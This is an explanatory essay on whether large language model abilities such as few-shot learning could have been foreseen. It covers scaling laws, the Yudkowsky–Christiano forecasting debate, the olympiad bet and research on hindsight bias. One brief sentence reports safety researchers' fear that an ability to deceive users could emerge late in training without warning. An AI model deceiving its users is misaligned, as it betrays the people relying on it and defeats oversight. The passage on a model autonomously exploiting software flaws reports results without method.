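# Were frontier AI capabilities unforeseeable? Hindsight and the record of forecasts

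## The claim that AI abilities could not have been foreseen

Large language models, the computer programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from very large amounts of text and can then answer questions, translate, summarise and write software. From about 2020, larger models showed abilities that their developers had not specifically trained into them, such as picking up a new task from a few examples. Developers, researchers and policy writers have often described these abilities as impossible to foresee. If they are right, governments and companies can know little about the next model before it exists.

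In *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022) at the AI company Anthropic wrote that "specific model capabilities, inputs, and outputs can't be predicted ahead of time", even though a model's overall performance improves smoothly with its size. A year later, in *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) used a similar idea as a premise for regulating "frontier" models, meaning highly capable general models that could be dangerous enough to threaten public safety. They warned that dangerous abilities can arise "unpredictably and undetected", both during development and after release, and called this the "Unexpected Capabilities Problem". By February 2026, the claim had appeared in an official survey of the science that over 100 experts helped prepare. In *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and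 colleagues (2026) wrote that developers "cannot always predict what behaviours will emerge" when they train new models.

These statements differ in strength. "Cannot always predict" is true if one behaviour ever surprised one developer, and hardly anyone would dispute it. "Can't be predicted", read as a general rule, is false if anyone correctly predicted even one specific ability. A single paper can contain both versions. In the body of their paper, Ganguli and colleagues wrote more carefully that performance on a specific task can "sometimes" emerge unpredictably, so a reader who sees only the short version takes away a much stronger claim.

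### What a language model is and how researchers test it

A language model trains on the simple task of predicting what comes next in a text. Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. Given a stretch of tokens, the model gives a probability to every token that might follow. A training algorithm compares this prediction with the token that did follow, then adjusts the model slightly so that it would have given that token a higher probability. Training repeats this step over an enormous quantity of text.

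The numbers the algorithm adjusts are the model's parameters. Most of them are weights, the strengths of the connections between the simple units that make up a neural network. Researchers often measure a model's size by its number of parameters. OpenAI's GPT-2 had 1.5 billion, and its successor GPT-3, which OpenAI announced in May 2020, had 175 billion.

Loss measures how badly a model predicts the next token in a text. The loss on each token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave that token, and developers average this over a large body of text. The loss is about 4.6 if the model gave the right token a probability of one in a hundred, about 0.69 if it gave a probability of one half, and zero if it was completely certain. Researchers have found that loss falls in a regular way as models, training data and computing power grow, and they call the formulas they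 fit to this pattern scaling laws.

Loss averages a model's errors in predicting text and doesn't measure any ability separately. Predicting the next word of a recipe and predicting the last digit of a sum count equally towards the average, and sums make up a tiny part of most text. A model could therefore go from bad to good at arithmetic while its average loss barely changed. Ganguli and colleagues compared specific abilities to daily weather and average loss to seasonal averages. Much of the disagreement about foresight arises because forecasting a model's loss is not enough to forecast what it can do.

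This first and largest stage of training is called pre-training. Developers usually follow it with post-training, in which they train the model further on chosen examples or reward it for good answers. Both stages change the model's weights. After training, people use the model by giving it a prompt, a piece of text to which it responds. An ordinary prompt does not change the weights.

In-context learning is the standard case of an unforeseen ability. It means doing a new task from instructions or examples in the prompt, with no change to the model's weights. Given three English words with their French translations and then a fourth English word, a model with this ability continues with the French for the fourth, although nobody trained it specifically to translate. Researchers call the examples "shots", so a few-shot test supplies a handful of solved examples and a zero-shot test supplies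 none. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*, a 2021 survey, described in-context learning in GPT-3 as a property "neither specifically trained for nor anticipated to arise".

Another frequent example is chain-of-thought prompting, in which the user has the model write out intermediate steps before it answers, sometimes just by adding a phrase such as "Let's think step by step". Anderljung and colleagues counted this among the techniques that users discovered after companies released their models and that markedly improved them. Developers have since built the technique into training. Bengio and colleagues describe "reasoning systems" that learn to produce such steps and need more computing power per use.

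Elicitation is the work of bringing out what a model can do, through prompting, tools or further training. It makes it harder to say when an ability "appeared", because a model may fail at a task with one prompt and succeed with another, so that people discover the ability only after the model was built.

Researchers measure AI abilities with benchmarks, which are standardised tests with a fixed set of tasks. One well-known benchmark, MMLU, consists of multiple-choice questions on which guessing scores 25%. A benchmark score is a proxy for an ability, and someone has to decide which score counts as having it.

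The word "emergent" also causes some confusion because it is defined in different ways. Jason Wei and colleagues defined an emergent ability in 2022 as one that is absent in smaller models and present in larger ones. Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), in *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, found several rival definitions in use, including a loose one that covers everything a model learns during pre-training without being taught it directly. The glossary of the first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) defines emergent behaviour as acting in ways that developers or users did not explicitly program or intend. Under that last definition, an ability could be emergent even if every expert had expected it, but writers on AI often confuse unintended results with unforeseen ones.

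### Who makes the claim, and what they use it for

The claim is most commonly used in arguments about safety testing. Companies test a model for dangerous abilities before they release it, but a test can only cover what its designers thought of. Anderljung and colleagues argued that specific abilities can improve suddenly as models grow, that there are far too many possible tasks to test them all, and that fine-tuning, tools and new prompts can add abilities after release. They concluded that regulators should require risk assessments and scrutiny by outside experts before release, and monitoring afterwards. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026), a study of how official definitions of AI changed, makes the related point that rules that rely on specifying and checking everything in advance become fragile when technology moves quickly.

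Developers use the claim to explain why they release models that they do not fully understand. Anderljung and colleagues quoted Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, who said that some of a model's abilities are discovered only once "a million people" can use it. They also quoted OpenAI, which wrote that "we cannot predict all of the beneficial ways people will use our technology", or all the ways people will abuse it. Both companies were defending release as a way to learn, not making excuses. But the claim can easily serve as an excuse, because if nobody could have known what a model would do, its developer cannot be blamed for failing to foresee it.

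OpenAI's sentence is also about uses rather than abilities. A company may know that its model writes fluent, persuasive letters and still fail to guess that somebody will use it to run a particular kind of fraud. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) likewise concedes that frontier developers "cannot predict all the ways" in which people will use their models. That is surely right, as it would be for the makers of most general tools, but it leaves open whether the developers could have predicted the abilities themselves.

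In April 2026, *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng et al., 2026) reported that Anthropic's model could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and every major web browser. An older Anthropic model, Opus 4.6, had turned flaws it found in the Firefox browser into working attacks twice in several hundred attempts. When the researchers repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, it produced 181 working attacks. "We did not explicitly train Mythos Preview to have these capabilities," they wrote, and they attributed the skill to general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy.

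That sentence makes the product sound more impressive, since a model that becomes an expert hacker as a by-product may have other unexpected talents. It also supports a call for caution. Anthropic limited the first release to a group of industry partners and open-source developers, and used the post to urge the rest of the industry to prepare its defences. The warning may be sincere even though it also flatters the model.

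Others use the claim only to urge caution. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, a textbook chapter from the French Center for AI Safety, list unpredictability among the "risk amplifiers" that make every other danger from AI more likely and more severe. Their reason is that abilities often arrive sooner than experts expect, so safety measures lag behind. This is a claim about speed, since an expert could foresee an ability exactly and still get its date wrong by several years. *Illusion or Algorithm?* (2025) records a worse fear among some safety researchers, that harmful abilities, such as deceiving users, could emerge late in training with no early warning.

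### Two opposite suspicions

The claim that AI abilities could not have been foreseen is useful to so many people that it invites suspicion. It may have been exaggerated through repetition, so that abilities someone could have foreseen, or did foresee, are now treated as complete surprises. This is called hindsight inflation, which means overstating, after an ability has appeared, how unforeseeable it was.

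The reception of Mythos Preview includes a small example of a claim becoming stronger when repeated. Carlini and colleagues wrote that they had not explicitly trained the model to have its hacking abilities. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, a news item from the education company DeepLearning.AI, restated this as Anthropic not having trained the model on security-related tasks. The restatement rules out any security work in the training material, which the original wording allowed. Neither version shows whether anyone expected the result.

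The British government's AI Security Institute has tracked the hacking skills of AI models since 2023, making its tests harder as the models improved. It judged Mythos Preview a step up in a field where performance was already rising rapidly. Two years earlier, the best models could barely complete beginner-level tasks. Still, the step does seem to have been large. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped*, from the research group Epoch AI, gathers about fifteen benchmarks of hacking skill and calls the model a major advance in developing attacks. The institute could have expected models to get better at hacking and still been surprised by how much better a single model was.

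The claim is also suspect because the word "new" can be misleading. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), a task may be new to the user, or missing from the stated aims of training, yet closely resemble material in the model's pre-training data. Success at such a task seems to come from nowhere, but someone who had examined the training text carefully might have expected it.

The opposite suspicion is that people now pretend to have known. Once a technology has succeeded, old papers look prescient and people forget the forecasts that failed. Hindsight bias is the tendency to see a past event as more predictable than it was. In *What the AI Insiders Knew (and When They Knew It)*, published in June 2026, Jeremy Andrews, who runs the web-development company Tag1, argues that OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and others knew scaling would work years before ChatGPT made it obvious, and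 that public papers and financial filings prove it.

Andrews and Ganguli and colleagues do not strictly contradict each other. A company could be confident that bigger models would be better, and spend accordingly, without any idea that a bigger model would learn tasks from examples or break into web browsers. To find out what anyone foresaw, one has to look at what people wrote before the ability appeared, how specific they were, and whether anyone took notice. A surprise can then turn out to be one of four things:

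- A genuine surprise is an outcome that no forecast named, or to which well-informed forecasters gave a low probability.
- An unread forecast is one that somebody published beforehand, and that the people who were later surprised had not read or had dismissed.
- An unread finding is an ability that researchers had already observed and reported in an existing model, while most of the field did not know of it.
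- A product of a definition or metric is a surprise that comes from how researchers defined or scored an ability, for instance when a gradual improvement looks sudden.

More than one of these verdicts can apply to the same ability. For example, researchers may have reported a weak form of it in a small model, most of their colleagues may have missed the report, and a much larger model may later have exceeded any level that forecasters thought likely.

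## What counts as having predicted an ability

People say that someone "called it" if they published a date and a probability, but also if they merely sounded optimistic a few years earlier. A stricter standard is needed to tell a surprise from a forecast that went unread.

A prediction is complete if the forecaster makes it publicly before the event, names an outcome that other people can check, gives a date or a scale (such as a model's size), attaches a probability, and states the conditions. Very few forecasts about AI meet all these requirements. An incomplete forecast can still deserve credit, but less than a complete one.

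### The parts of a prediction

Philosophers have long disagreed about why it should matter that a prediction comes before the event. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) traces the dispute to the nineteenth century. In 1921 the economist John Maynard Keynes called the special virtue of prediction "altogether imaginary". He argued that people who propose a hypothesis in advance usually have some independent reason for it, and that this reason is what supports the hypothesis. On his view, a lucky guess gains no support from being made before the event.

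A thought experiment by the philosopher Patrick Maher supports the opposite view. One person watches 99 coin flips, then recites the results and predicts that the 100th flip will be heads. Another person writes down the same 100 results before anyone has flipped the coin, and the first 99 turn out to be right. Both now hold the same theory about the 100 flips, but most people would trust the second person far more about the last one. Guessing 99 flips by luck is extremely unlikely, so the second person very probably has a reliable method.

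Keynes's and Maher's views are more similar than they seem, since both treat an early prediction as a sign of something else, either good reasons or a good method. Someone who explained in 2021 why large models learn from examples may well have been right, but the explanation is not evidence that they could have predicted this ability in 2018.

Researchers who made no forecast at the time can still run a backtest, applying a prediction method to only the information available at an earlier date. Backtests are weaker than forecasts because knowledge of the outcome leaks into them. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) illustrates one kind of leak with a time traveller. If a visitor from 2035 asks you whether humans will find alien life before 2040, and can already mark your answer, you can deduce that the answer is yes, because nobody could confirm a no until 2040. Similarly,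 people who ask today whether an observer in 2018 could have predicted few-shot learning have already picked out the ability that arrived from all those the observer might have considered.

Publication matters because outsiders cannot check a private expectation, and people misremember what they expected. In late 2021 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on the dangers of AI, and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had worked at OpenAI, argued online about how suddenly AI would become powerful. When Christiano said that GPT-3 had fitted his expectations, Yudkowsky replied that he needed to have said so in advance, "ideally where other people can see". Spending can partly substitute for a published prediction, and another participant pointed out that OpenAI had in effect made one by betting heavily on larger models. That bet shows that the company expected better models, but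 not which abilities it expected them to have.

The outcome also has to be checkable. *Types of specification problems in forecasting* advises question writers to define their terms and leave little discretion to whoever decides the result. Even careful people fall short of this. Yudkowsky and Christiano bet on whether an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest for school students. They sometimes spoke of an AI that could do it "by the end of 2025" and sometimes of an AI built before the 2025 contest, which took place in July. On the page of a prediction market about the bet, *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, Christiano called this the largest point of confusion and said he had meant an AI built before the contest. If an AI had first reached gold-medal level in October 2025, Yudkowsky would have won on one reading and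 lost on the other.

A forecast that gives neither a date nor a model size can never be proved wrong, because the forecaster can always say the ability will appear later or in a bigger model. A forecaster might also correctly predict the size at which an ability appears but get the year wrong, because a model's size depends on how much its developer is willing to spend.

A forecast can also be vague about how likely an event is, and giving a probability removes that vagueness. Yudkowsky wrote that he "would not be surprised at all" if AI solved a run of theorem-proving problems in 2023 and won the olympiad in 2024. Christiano asked how unsurprised, because someone might use those words about an event with a 2% chance. Yudkowsky then gave a probability of at least 16%.

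Finally, a forecast needs to state its conditions. Christiano and Yudkowsky based their bet on a public challenge that required the AI's developers to release it as open source before the contest. Yudkowsky complained that this could make a forecast false even if the technical ability existed, and Christiano was happy to ignore the requirement. For language models, the most important conditions concern elicitation. A forecast that a model of a certain size will do arithmetic means little unless the forecaster specifies whether the model gets solved examples, a calculator or extra training.

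### Three grades of forecast

A trend forecast predicts an aggregate quantity, such as loss, without naming any particular ability. For example, Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a blog post about the 2021 debate, extends a line through past results on the Penn Treebank, a collection of English text used to score language models. The line reaches 0.62 in about 2027. The post calls this measure perplexity, but perplexity cannot fall below 1, so the figure must be in bits per character, a version of loss averaged over characters instead of tokens. The forecast has a date and a number and could easily turn out wrong, but it does not include what a model at 0.62 would be able to do.

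An ability forecast names an ability but gives no date, scale or probability. In the 2021 debate, Yudkowsky guessed that a model like GPT-3 must already contain enough understanding to translate between Chinese and English as fluently as a native speaker, if researchers could find the right way to train it. He declined to say when they would, because "what predictably happens later is extremely hard to time". He did give some indication of scale, adding that 170 billion weights would probably be enough. Anyone who had read his guess could not later call fluent machine translation unforeseen, but nobody could have used it to plan a budget or a safety test.

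A dated forecast names an ability, the level a system will reach, and the date or scale by which it will reach it, ideally with a probability. One example is Christiano (2022), *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, which gives an 8% chance that an AI built before the contest would win gold at one of the olympiads from 2022 to 2025, under the time limits of the public challenge. Christiano put Yudkowsky's figure at 16%. He also gave a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem in one of those years, which he defined as usually the sixth problem, but the third for certain combinations of topics. His estimates started much lower, at around 1% for 2024, and he raised them after reading ten years of past papers.

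In July 2025 OpenAI announced that an experimental model had reached gold-medal level on that year's Olympiad problems. Willison (2025), in *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*, quotes OpenAI researcher Alexander Wei as saying that the model worked in two sessions of four and a half hours, had no tools or internet access, and wrote its proofs in ordinary language. The prediction market later settled on yes, and Christiano confirmed the result.

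A forecast with a higher grade doesn't automatically deserve more credit. The philosopher Karl Popper held that confirmations should count only when they come from risky predictions, ones that people who did not know the theory would have expected to fail. "Next year's best model will score higher on most benchmarks than this year's" has a date and a checkable outcome, but hardly anyone would bet against it. Judging a correct forecast therefore also requires knowing how unlikely the outcome seemed to other people.

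### Surprise depends on who is surprised

Several measures of surprise exist. Modirshanechi, Brea and Gerstner (2022), in *A taxonomy of surprise definitions*, compared 18 that scientists use to study the brain. One of the most common comes from information theory and measures how unlikely an event was in the eyes of a particular person. It is called surprisal:

surprisal = −log₂(p)

Here p is the probability the person gave the event beforehand, and the result is in bits. An event with a probability of one half carries 1 bit, one with a probability of one quarter carries 2, and each further halving adds another bit. An event the person thought certain carries 0 bits.

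Suppose one forecaster gave an ability a 1% chance of appearing by 2025, another gave it 40%, and it appeared in time. Its appearance carries about 6.6 bits of surprise for the first forecaster and about 1.3 for the second. Both figures are correct, because surprise depends on the probability each forecaster assigned and is not a property of the ability. The gap of 5.3 bits is log₂(40), because the second forecaster thought the event 40 times as likely.

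A language model's loss is its average surprisal per token, usually calculated with natural logarithms instead of base 2.

The olympiad bet shows how the measure divides credit between two forecasters.

| Forecaster | Probability of gold | Surprisal if an AI wins gold | Surprisal if none does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano | 8% | 3.64 bits | 0.12 bits |
| Yudkowsky | 16% | 2.64 bits | 0.25 bits |

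Before the result, Christiano said that Yudkowsky would gain 1 bit of credit over him if an AI won gold, and that he would gain an eighth of a bit over Yudkowsky if none did. One bit is a small advantage, equal to that of someone who knew how a coin would land over someone who thought the odds were even. Christiano accepted that such updates are slow and said he would have preferred a larger collection of bets.

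Yudkowsky won without having expected the result, since he thought it about five times as likely that no AI would win gold. The question of whether he predicted it therefore has no yes-or-no answer, and the most accurate reply is that he gave it 16% when others gave it 8%. The result seems to have surprised at least these two men. In late 2021, the forecasting website Metaculus also put the chance at about 8%, for a version that included the open-source condition, and its median date was 2039.

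Other people were less surprised. One commenter on the bet gave 30%, or 1.7 bits of surprise. Another thought that most people in deep learning would give more than 16%, even without inside knowledge of theorem-proving projects. Christiano had said he was trying to ignore whatever he knew about AI companies' plans. Someone who had seen OpenAI's internal results in early July 2025 would presumably have given a far higher number than any of them. "Nobody expected it" is therefore incomplete without details of whose expectations are meant, what those people knew, and when.

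Surprisal also depends on whether a forecaster allows for abrupt change. Modirshanechi and colleagues give a formula for a person who thinks that the rules might change abruptly. It averages an event's probability if the old pattern holds and its probability if the pattern breaks, weighted by the chance of a break. Suppose a forecaster gives an ability a 1% chance if current trends continue and a 30% chance if they break, and thinks a break has a 20% chance. The overall probability is 0.8 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 0.30, or 6.8%, so the surprisal if the ability appears is 3.9 bits. For a forecaster who ignored the possibility of a break, it would be 6.6 bits.

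This is close to the difference between the two men. Christiano expected trends to continue in most cases, while Yudkowsky said that they might continue or break. Probabilities must add up to one, so a forecaster who allows for more breaks has to give less probability to a trend continuing. That forecaster will be a little more surprised each time one does, which is why Christiano stood to gain an eighth of a bit.

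### Unforeseen, unforeseeable and never asked

An ability was unforeseen if nobody named it in writing beforehand, so a single earlier forecast is enough to show that it was foreseen. Calling an ability unforeseeable is a much stronger claim, because it means that nobody could have predicted it from the information available at the time. The lack of a forecast does not prove this. A well-reasoned forecast would disprove it, but a lucky guess would not, if Keynes was right.

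Often, though, nobody asked whether a model would gain a particular ability. Forecasters can only be wrong about questions they consider, and few people before 2020 listed what a language model a hundred times larger might do. Surprisal can't be calculated for someone who never considered an outcome, because they gave it no probability p. That person may be astonished when the ability appears, but their astonishment is no evidence that it would have seemed unlikely if someone had raised it.

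Terje Aven, who studies risk, makes similar distinctions in *Implications of black swans to the foundations and practice of risk assessment* (2015). He defines a black swan as an extreme event that is surprising relative to someone's knowledge or beliefs. It may be something nobody knew about, something other people knew about, or something people had considered and judged too improbable to worry about. Someone who missed what others knew should read more widely, and someone who dismissed a known possibility should reconsider how improbable it was.

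Matthew Barnett, who wrote AI questions for Metaculus, argued during the 2021 debate that a lack of forecasts counts against a theory only if its supporters were making forecasts of that kind at all. Another participant replied that predicting a model's abilities from its size would be enormously valuable, commercially and for safety, so if nobody had done it, it was probably too hard.

That reply has some force, but it assumes that people who can make such forecasts publish them. A company with a good method has a strong reason to keep it private, and individuals have little to gain from publishing. Christiano observed that because he kept offering rough guesses, he would look worse in retrospect than someone who offered none, and that this is a large part of why people mostly don't offer them.

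### Was GPT-3 predictable?

The 2021 debate is a good test of these definitions because its participants were well informed, disagreed sharply, and seldom said which grade of forecast they meant. Yudkowsky and Christiano held a long discussion that September, and the argument about GPT-3 took place in the comments on the published transcript. Christiano expected AI to transform the world gradually, with weaker versions of each advance arriving first, while Yudkowsky expected much more abrupt change. Each thought GPT-3 fit his own view better.

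Barnett supported Christiano with a chart of Penn Treebank results over time. GPT-3's result was below the earlier trend, so it was a jump, but in his view "not a very shocking one". Ordinary progress would have reached the same score in one or two more years. He suggested that OpenAI had spent heavily on computing power and so got ahead.

Gwern Branwen, an essayist who had made the case for scaling in 2020, thought this missed the point. People cared about GPT-3 because of what it could do, which they could not infer from its Penn Treebank score. A model that scores 0.95 bits per character is a toy and one at 0.90 is largely useless, but nothing about the scores suggests that a model at 0.80 will be useful. Branwen wrote an imaginary interview with a trend forecaster who can extrapolate the trend in scores but has no idea at what score a model could hack computers, or at what size few-shot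 learning would emerge.

Barnett argued that the result had been fairly predictable. Branwen asked him for a link to anyone who had said in 2018 that a 1.5-billion-parameter model would behave like GPT-2, and that few-shot learning would follow at roughly ten times that size. Barnett said he had none, but called this "a different and far more specific question" than whether language models would reach GPT-3's measured level.

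Barnett was right that these are different questions. He was defending a trend forecast, while Branwen was asking for a dated forecast of a named ability at a stated scale. Both main claims can be true. An observer in 2018 could have extended the trend to roughly GPT-3's score, but Barnett could name nobody who had said what a model with that score would do.

Barnett's other arguments strengthened the case he made with his chart. He noted that scores on specific tasks often follow perplexity, the general measure, closely. In a Google paper on a chatbot, people's ratings of how sensible and specific its replies were rose almost in a straight line as perplexity fell. He found it a little suspicious that the things that supposedly jumped were always the ones that were hard to measure. He also thought that GPT-3 had continued an existing trend, as people who trust trends would expect.

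One participant defended this kind of forecasting by comparing it with computer chips. People could not predict the iPhone from the steady growth in the number of transistors on a chip, but they could predict that more surprising products were on the way. Those who took the trend seriously were better prepared than those who waited for specifics.

The chart was still a backtest, since Barnett drew it in 2021 with GPT-3's result in view. When Branwen asked who would have expected this, he described competent observers in 2018 who extrapolate trends, but did not name one who had published the line. Yudkowsky pointed out that choosing which line to draw is also easier afterwards. Branwen's imaginary forecaster admits picking the measure from thousands of others after it turned out to work. A defender of the measure answered that it is close to a continuous version of Alan Turing's imitation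 game, the 1950 test of whether a machine can pass for a person in conversation. That resemblance was a reason to take the measure seriously before 2018, but few people seem to have done so.

Branwen's best argument is that the link between the smooth measure and the abilities was unknown. Another participant explained how a gradual process can still surprise everyone. Developers increase model size in large steps. GPT-3, for example, had over a hundred times as many parameters as GPT-2, so an ability that improves smoothly with size can be almost absent in one model and well developed in the next. He thought this had happened with arithmetic.

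But the challenge to Barnett was hard to meet. Someone who wrote in 2018 that larger language models would learn tasks from examples, but gave no size, would have failed it despite foreseeing the ability. Failing to find a forecast of the highest grade does not show that nobody made one of a lower grade. In the same debate, Yudkowsky gave Anthropic's Dario Amodei some credit for GPT-2 and GPT-3 because he "clearly called it in advance". He did not say whether Amodei had predicted the trend, the abilities or the scale.

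Christiano and Yudkowsky argued mainly about how to forecast better in future. Yudkowsky accused believers in gradual change of a shell game, pointing to a smooth line whenever an ability jumps and then promising that future progress will be smooth too. Christiano called this bogus. He was willing to forecast jobs, revenue or any existing benchmark, and he invited Yudkowsky to propose other measures if those seemed too dull. He suspected that the spikes that impressed Branwen came mostly from how abilities were measured. If Yudkowsky would not commit to anything measurable, nobody could find out whose forecasts were better.

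Yudkowsky answered that the events he cared about were milestones, which are often hard to define even afterwards. One could say GPT-3 "started to be useful without retraining", but that is a poor basis for a bet, and finding the right milestone in advance is much harder than noticing it later. The difficulty is real, because before GPT-3 someone would have had to think of measuring few-shot learning, choose the tasks and decide what score was good enough.

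Yet the difficulty does not excuse a view that never commits to a checkable outcome, because such a view will seem to fit whatever happens. Yudkowsky offered forecasts of abilities, or general warnings that something important would jump, while Christiano wanted forecasts with dates. The olympiad gave them one of the few questions that both would put numbers on. Christiano admitted that it bore only loosely on their larger disagreement, since there was almost no trend in theorem-proving to extrapolate.

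### Questions to ask of a claimed prediction

The order below matters, because a bad answer to an early question often makes the later ones unnecessary.

1. **When did the forecaster write it down, and who could read it then?** If the answer is "afterwards", it is a backtest or a memory.
2. **What does it name?** A forecast of lower loss or better models in general is a trend forecast, and cannot show that anyone foresaw a particular ability.
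3. **What result would have proved it wrong?** If the forecaster could have claimed success whatever happened, it deserves no credit.
4. **By what date, or at what scale?** Without either, the most it can be is an ability forecast.
5. **Under what conditions?** The forecast and the later test should allow the same prompts, tools and extra training.
6. **What probability did the forecaster give, and what did other informed people give at the time?** The gap between them measures how much the forecaster knew that others did not.
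7. **What else did the same person predict?** One success among many failures may be luck.
8. **If no forecast turns up, had anyone asked the question?** If not, the ability was unforeseen, and whether anyone could have foreseen it is still open.

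## Errors in looking back: hindsight bias, its reverse and the choice of forecasts

Anyone who judges today whether an AI ability was foreseeable already knows that it appeared. Psychologists have studied the effect of such knowledge on judgment since the 1970s and have mostly found that it makes people overstate how predictable an event was. Under some conditions, though, people understate it, and hindsight inflation about AI would be an error of this second kind.

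### Judging an event after learning how it ended

The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff (2003), in *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, a reprint of his 1975 paper, described three experiments with students in Israel. The students first read a passage of about 150 words on an event they were unlikely to know. One passage covered a war that began in 1814 between the British in India and the Gurkhas of Nepal. The Gurkhas had only about 12,000 men, but the mountains suited their tactics, and the older British commanders had learned to fight on plains. The students then assigned probabilities, adding up to 100%, to four outcomes: a British victory, a Gurkha victory, a stalemate with a peace settlement and a stalemate without one.

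One group made its estimates without learning the result. Four other groups read the same passage with a final sentence added that presented one of the four outcomes as the true one. Only one of these endings was true, so most of the students who read an ending read a false one. If their estimates moved towards whichever ending they had read, real knowledge of the war could not explain the shift.

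Students who had read no ending gave a British victory a 33.8% chance on average, while those who had read that the British won gave it 57.2%. For a Gurkha victory, the average was 21.3% among students who had read no ending and 38.4% among those who had read that the Gurkhas won. Fischhoff repeated the test with three more events and several classes, for 24 comparisons in all. In every one, students who had read an outcome gave it a higher probability than students who had read no ending, by an average of 10.8 percentage points. He called the effect "creeping determinism".

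He then asked 80 other students to read an ending and answer as they would have without it. The ending still raised their estimates by 9.2 points, which was not statistically distinguishable from the original 10.8. Another class guessed how students who knew no ending had answered, and their guesses also leaned towards the reported outcome, by 8.7 points. A researcher who tries to recall how language models looked in 2018 faces much the same task as these students, and trying to ignore the ending did not help them much.

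Some of the rise can be legitimate. Fischhoff imagined a judge who has seen four wars of the same kind, two of which the Gurkhas won. If the Gurkhas win a fifth, the judge should then put their chances in such a war above 50%. Similarly, GPT-3's success was good evidence that large language models tend to learn from examples, so it was reasonable to be more confident of this in 2021 than in 2019. The mistake is to believe that one would have been as confident in 2019.

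### Remembering one's own predictions

Before President Nixon visited China and the Soviet Union in 1972, Fischhoff and Beyth (1974), in *I Knew It Would Happen*, asked Israeli students to estimate the probability of 15 possible outcomes of each trip, such as a meeting between Nixon and Mao or an agreement on a joint space programme. After the trips, they unexpectedly asked the students to recall their estimates, or to reconstruct them if they had forgotten. The students then marked which outcomes they believed had happened.

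For events they believed had happened, most students tended to remember giving higher probabilities than they really had. This was true of 67% of those who answered about two weeks after predicting and 84% of those who answered after three to six months. The opposite error, remembering too low a probability for events that had not happened, was much weaker, and only 57% of students showed it.

Fischhoff and Beyth also fitted a line to the typical remembered probability for each original one. For events that students believed had happened, with all figures in percent, it was:

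remembered = 54 + 0.37 × original

A student who had given an event 20% would therefore remember about 61% if it happened. An event originally given 5% would be remembered at 56%, which lowers its surprisal from 4.3 bits to 0.8. For events that students believed had not happened, the line was 7 + 0.63 × original, so 20% stayed at about 20%.

By the students' own account, about 10% of the events they had given no chance of happening did happen, as did 16% of those they had put at 5%. The forecasts they remembered making contained almost no such surprises. Students who had made no predictions beforehand, and afterwards reconstructed what they would have said, showed a bias of about the same size. Writing a forecast down therefore protects against hindsight bias only if someone later looks it up.

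The reception of GPT-3 is a loosely documented example of hindsight bias among AI researchers. In *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* (May 2022), Gwern Branwen recalled that researchers had scoffed at the paper when it came out and thought the gains too small for such a large model. Half a year later, he wrote, researchers were "scrambling to pontificate about how they had predicted it all along", and some called the result obvious, something one got just by extrapolating.

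Branwen neither named nor quoted these researchers, so nobody can compare what they said in early 2020 with what they said at the end of that year. Some may really have expected the result. As an early advocate of scaling, Branwen looks good in a story about scoffers who became late converts. That is a reason to treat his account with care, but it doesn't prove that he slanted it.

*Hindsight Bias*, a research review by Roese and Vohs (2012), divides the bias into three beliefs that people often confuse: "I said it would happen", "It had to happen" and "I knew it would happen". The researchers in Branwen's account expressed at least two of these, since they remembered predicting GPT-3 and thought it inevitable. Roese and Vohs noted that an event seems more inevitable when people have a simple causal explanation for it. People can explain GPT-3 very simply, by saying that its developers made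 the model much bigger.

### How strong the bias is

More than 800 psychology papers have addressed hindsight bias, and the average effect is modest. Christensen-Szalanski and Willham (1991), in *The hindsight bias*, pooled 122 studies and found a correlation of 0.17, which they called small. Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues (2004), in *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias*, pooled 95 studies and found an average gap of 0.39 standard deviations. The two results are similar, since a correlation of 0.17 corresponds to a gap of about 0.35 standard deviations. With a gap of 0.39, the average person who knows the outcome gives it a higher probability than about 65% of people who do not.

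Attempts to repeat Fischhoff's experiments have had mixed results. *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias* (2021) reports a close replication of the experiment in which students tried to ignore the ending. With 890 participants, it found a gap of 0.60 standard deviations, which is larger than usual. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an online atlas of replications, lists this successful replication and two failed ones, from 2024 and 2025. Both failed studies also examined symptoms of depression, and they may be two reports of the same experiment.

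A 2026 study is closer to the case of AI because it examined how expected research results seem afterwards. Blank, Kieslich and colleagues asked whether scientists who register their predictions in advance are less prone to hindsight bias, and found no sign of the bias. In a passage that Mark Rubin quotes in his newsletter, they concluded that "the generality of the hindsight bias phenomenon has been overestimated". The bias is probably real but far from universal, so we can't assume that a particular researcher who claims foresight is showing it.

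Expertise doesn't seem to protect people reliably from hindsight bias. Roese and Vohs recommend having people explain how things could have turned out differently, and they cite a study in which doctors who gave a reason for each competing diagnosis showed less of the bias. They advise stopping at two or three alternatives, since people who struggle to think of ten may decide that the real outcome was inevitable. However, Guilbault and colleagues found that studies that tried to reduce the bias did not show smaller effects than others. For GPT-3, people could consider that a larger model might only have memorised more text, or that learning from examples might have needed a different design.

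### "I could never have seen it coming"

The evidence for the reverse error is thinner and more disputed. Mazursky and Ofir (1990), in *I could never have expected it to happen*, claimed to have found it in people who met unexpected outcomes. Mark and Mellor (1994), in *we don′t expect it happened*, objected that the participants had rated a product's quality, not the likelihood of an event. Someone who has just seen an excellent product may rate a similar one lower by contrast, without any view about what was foreseeable.

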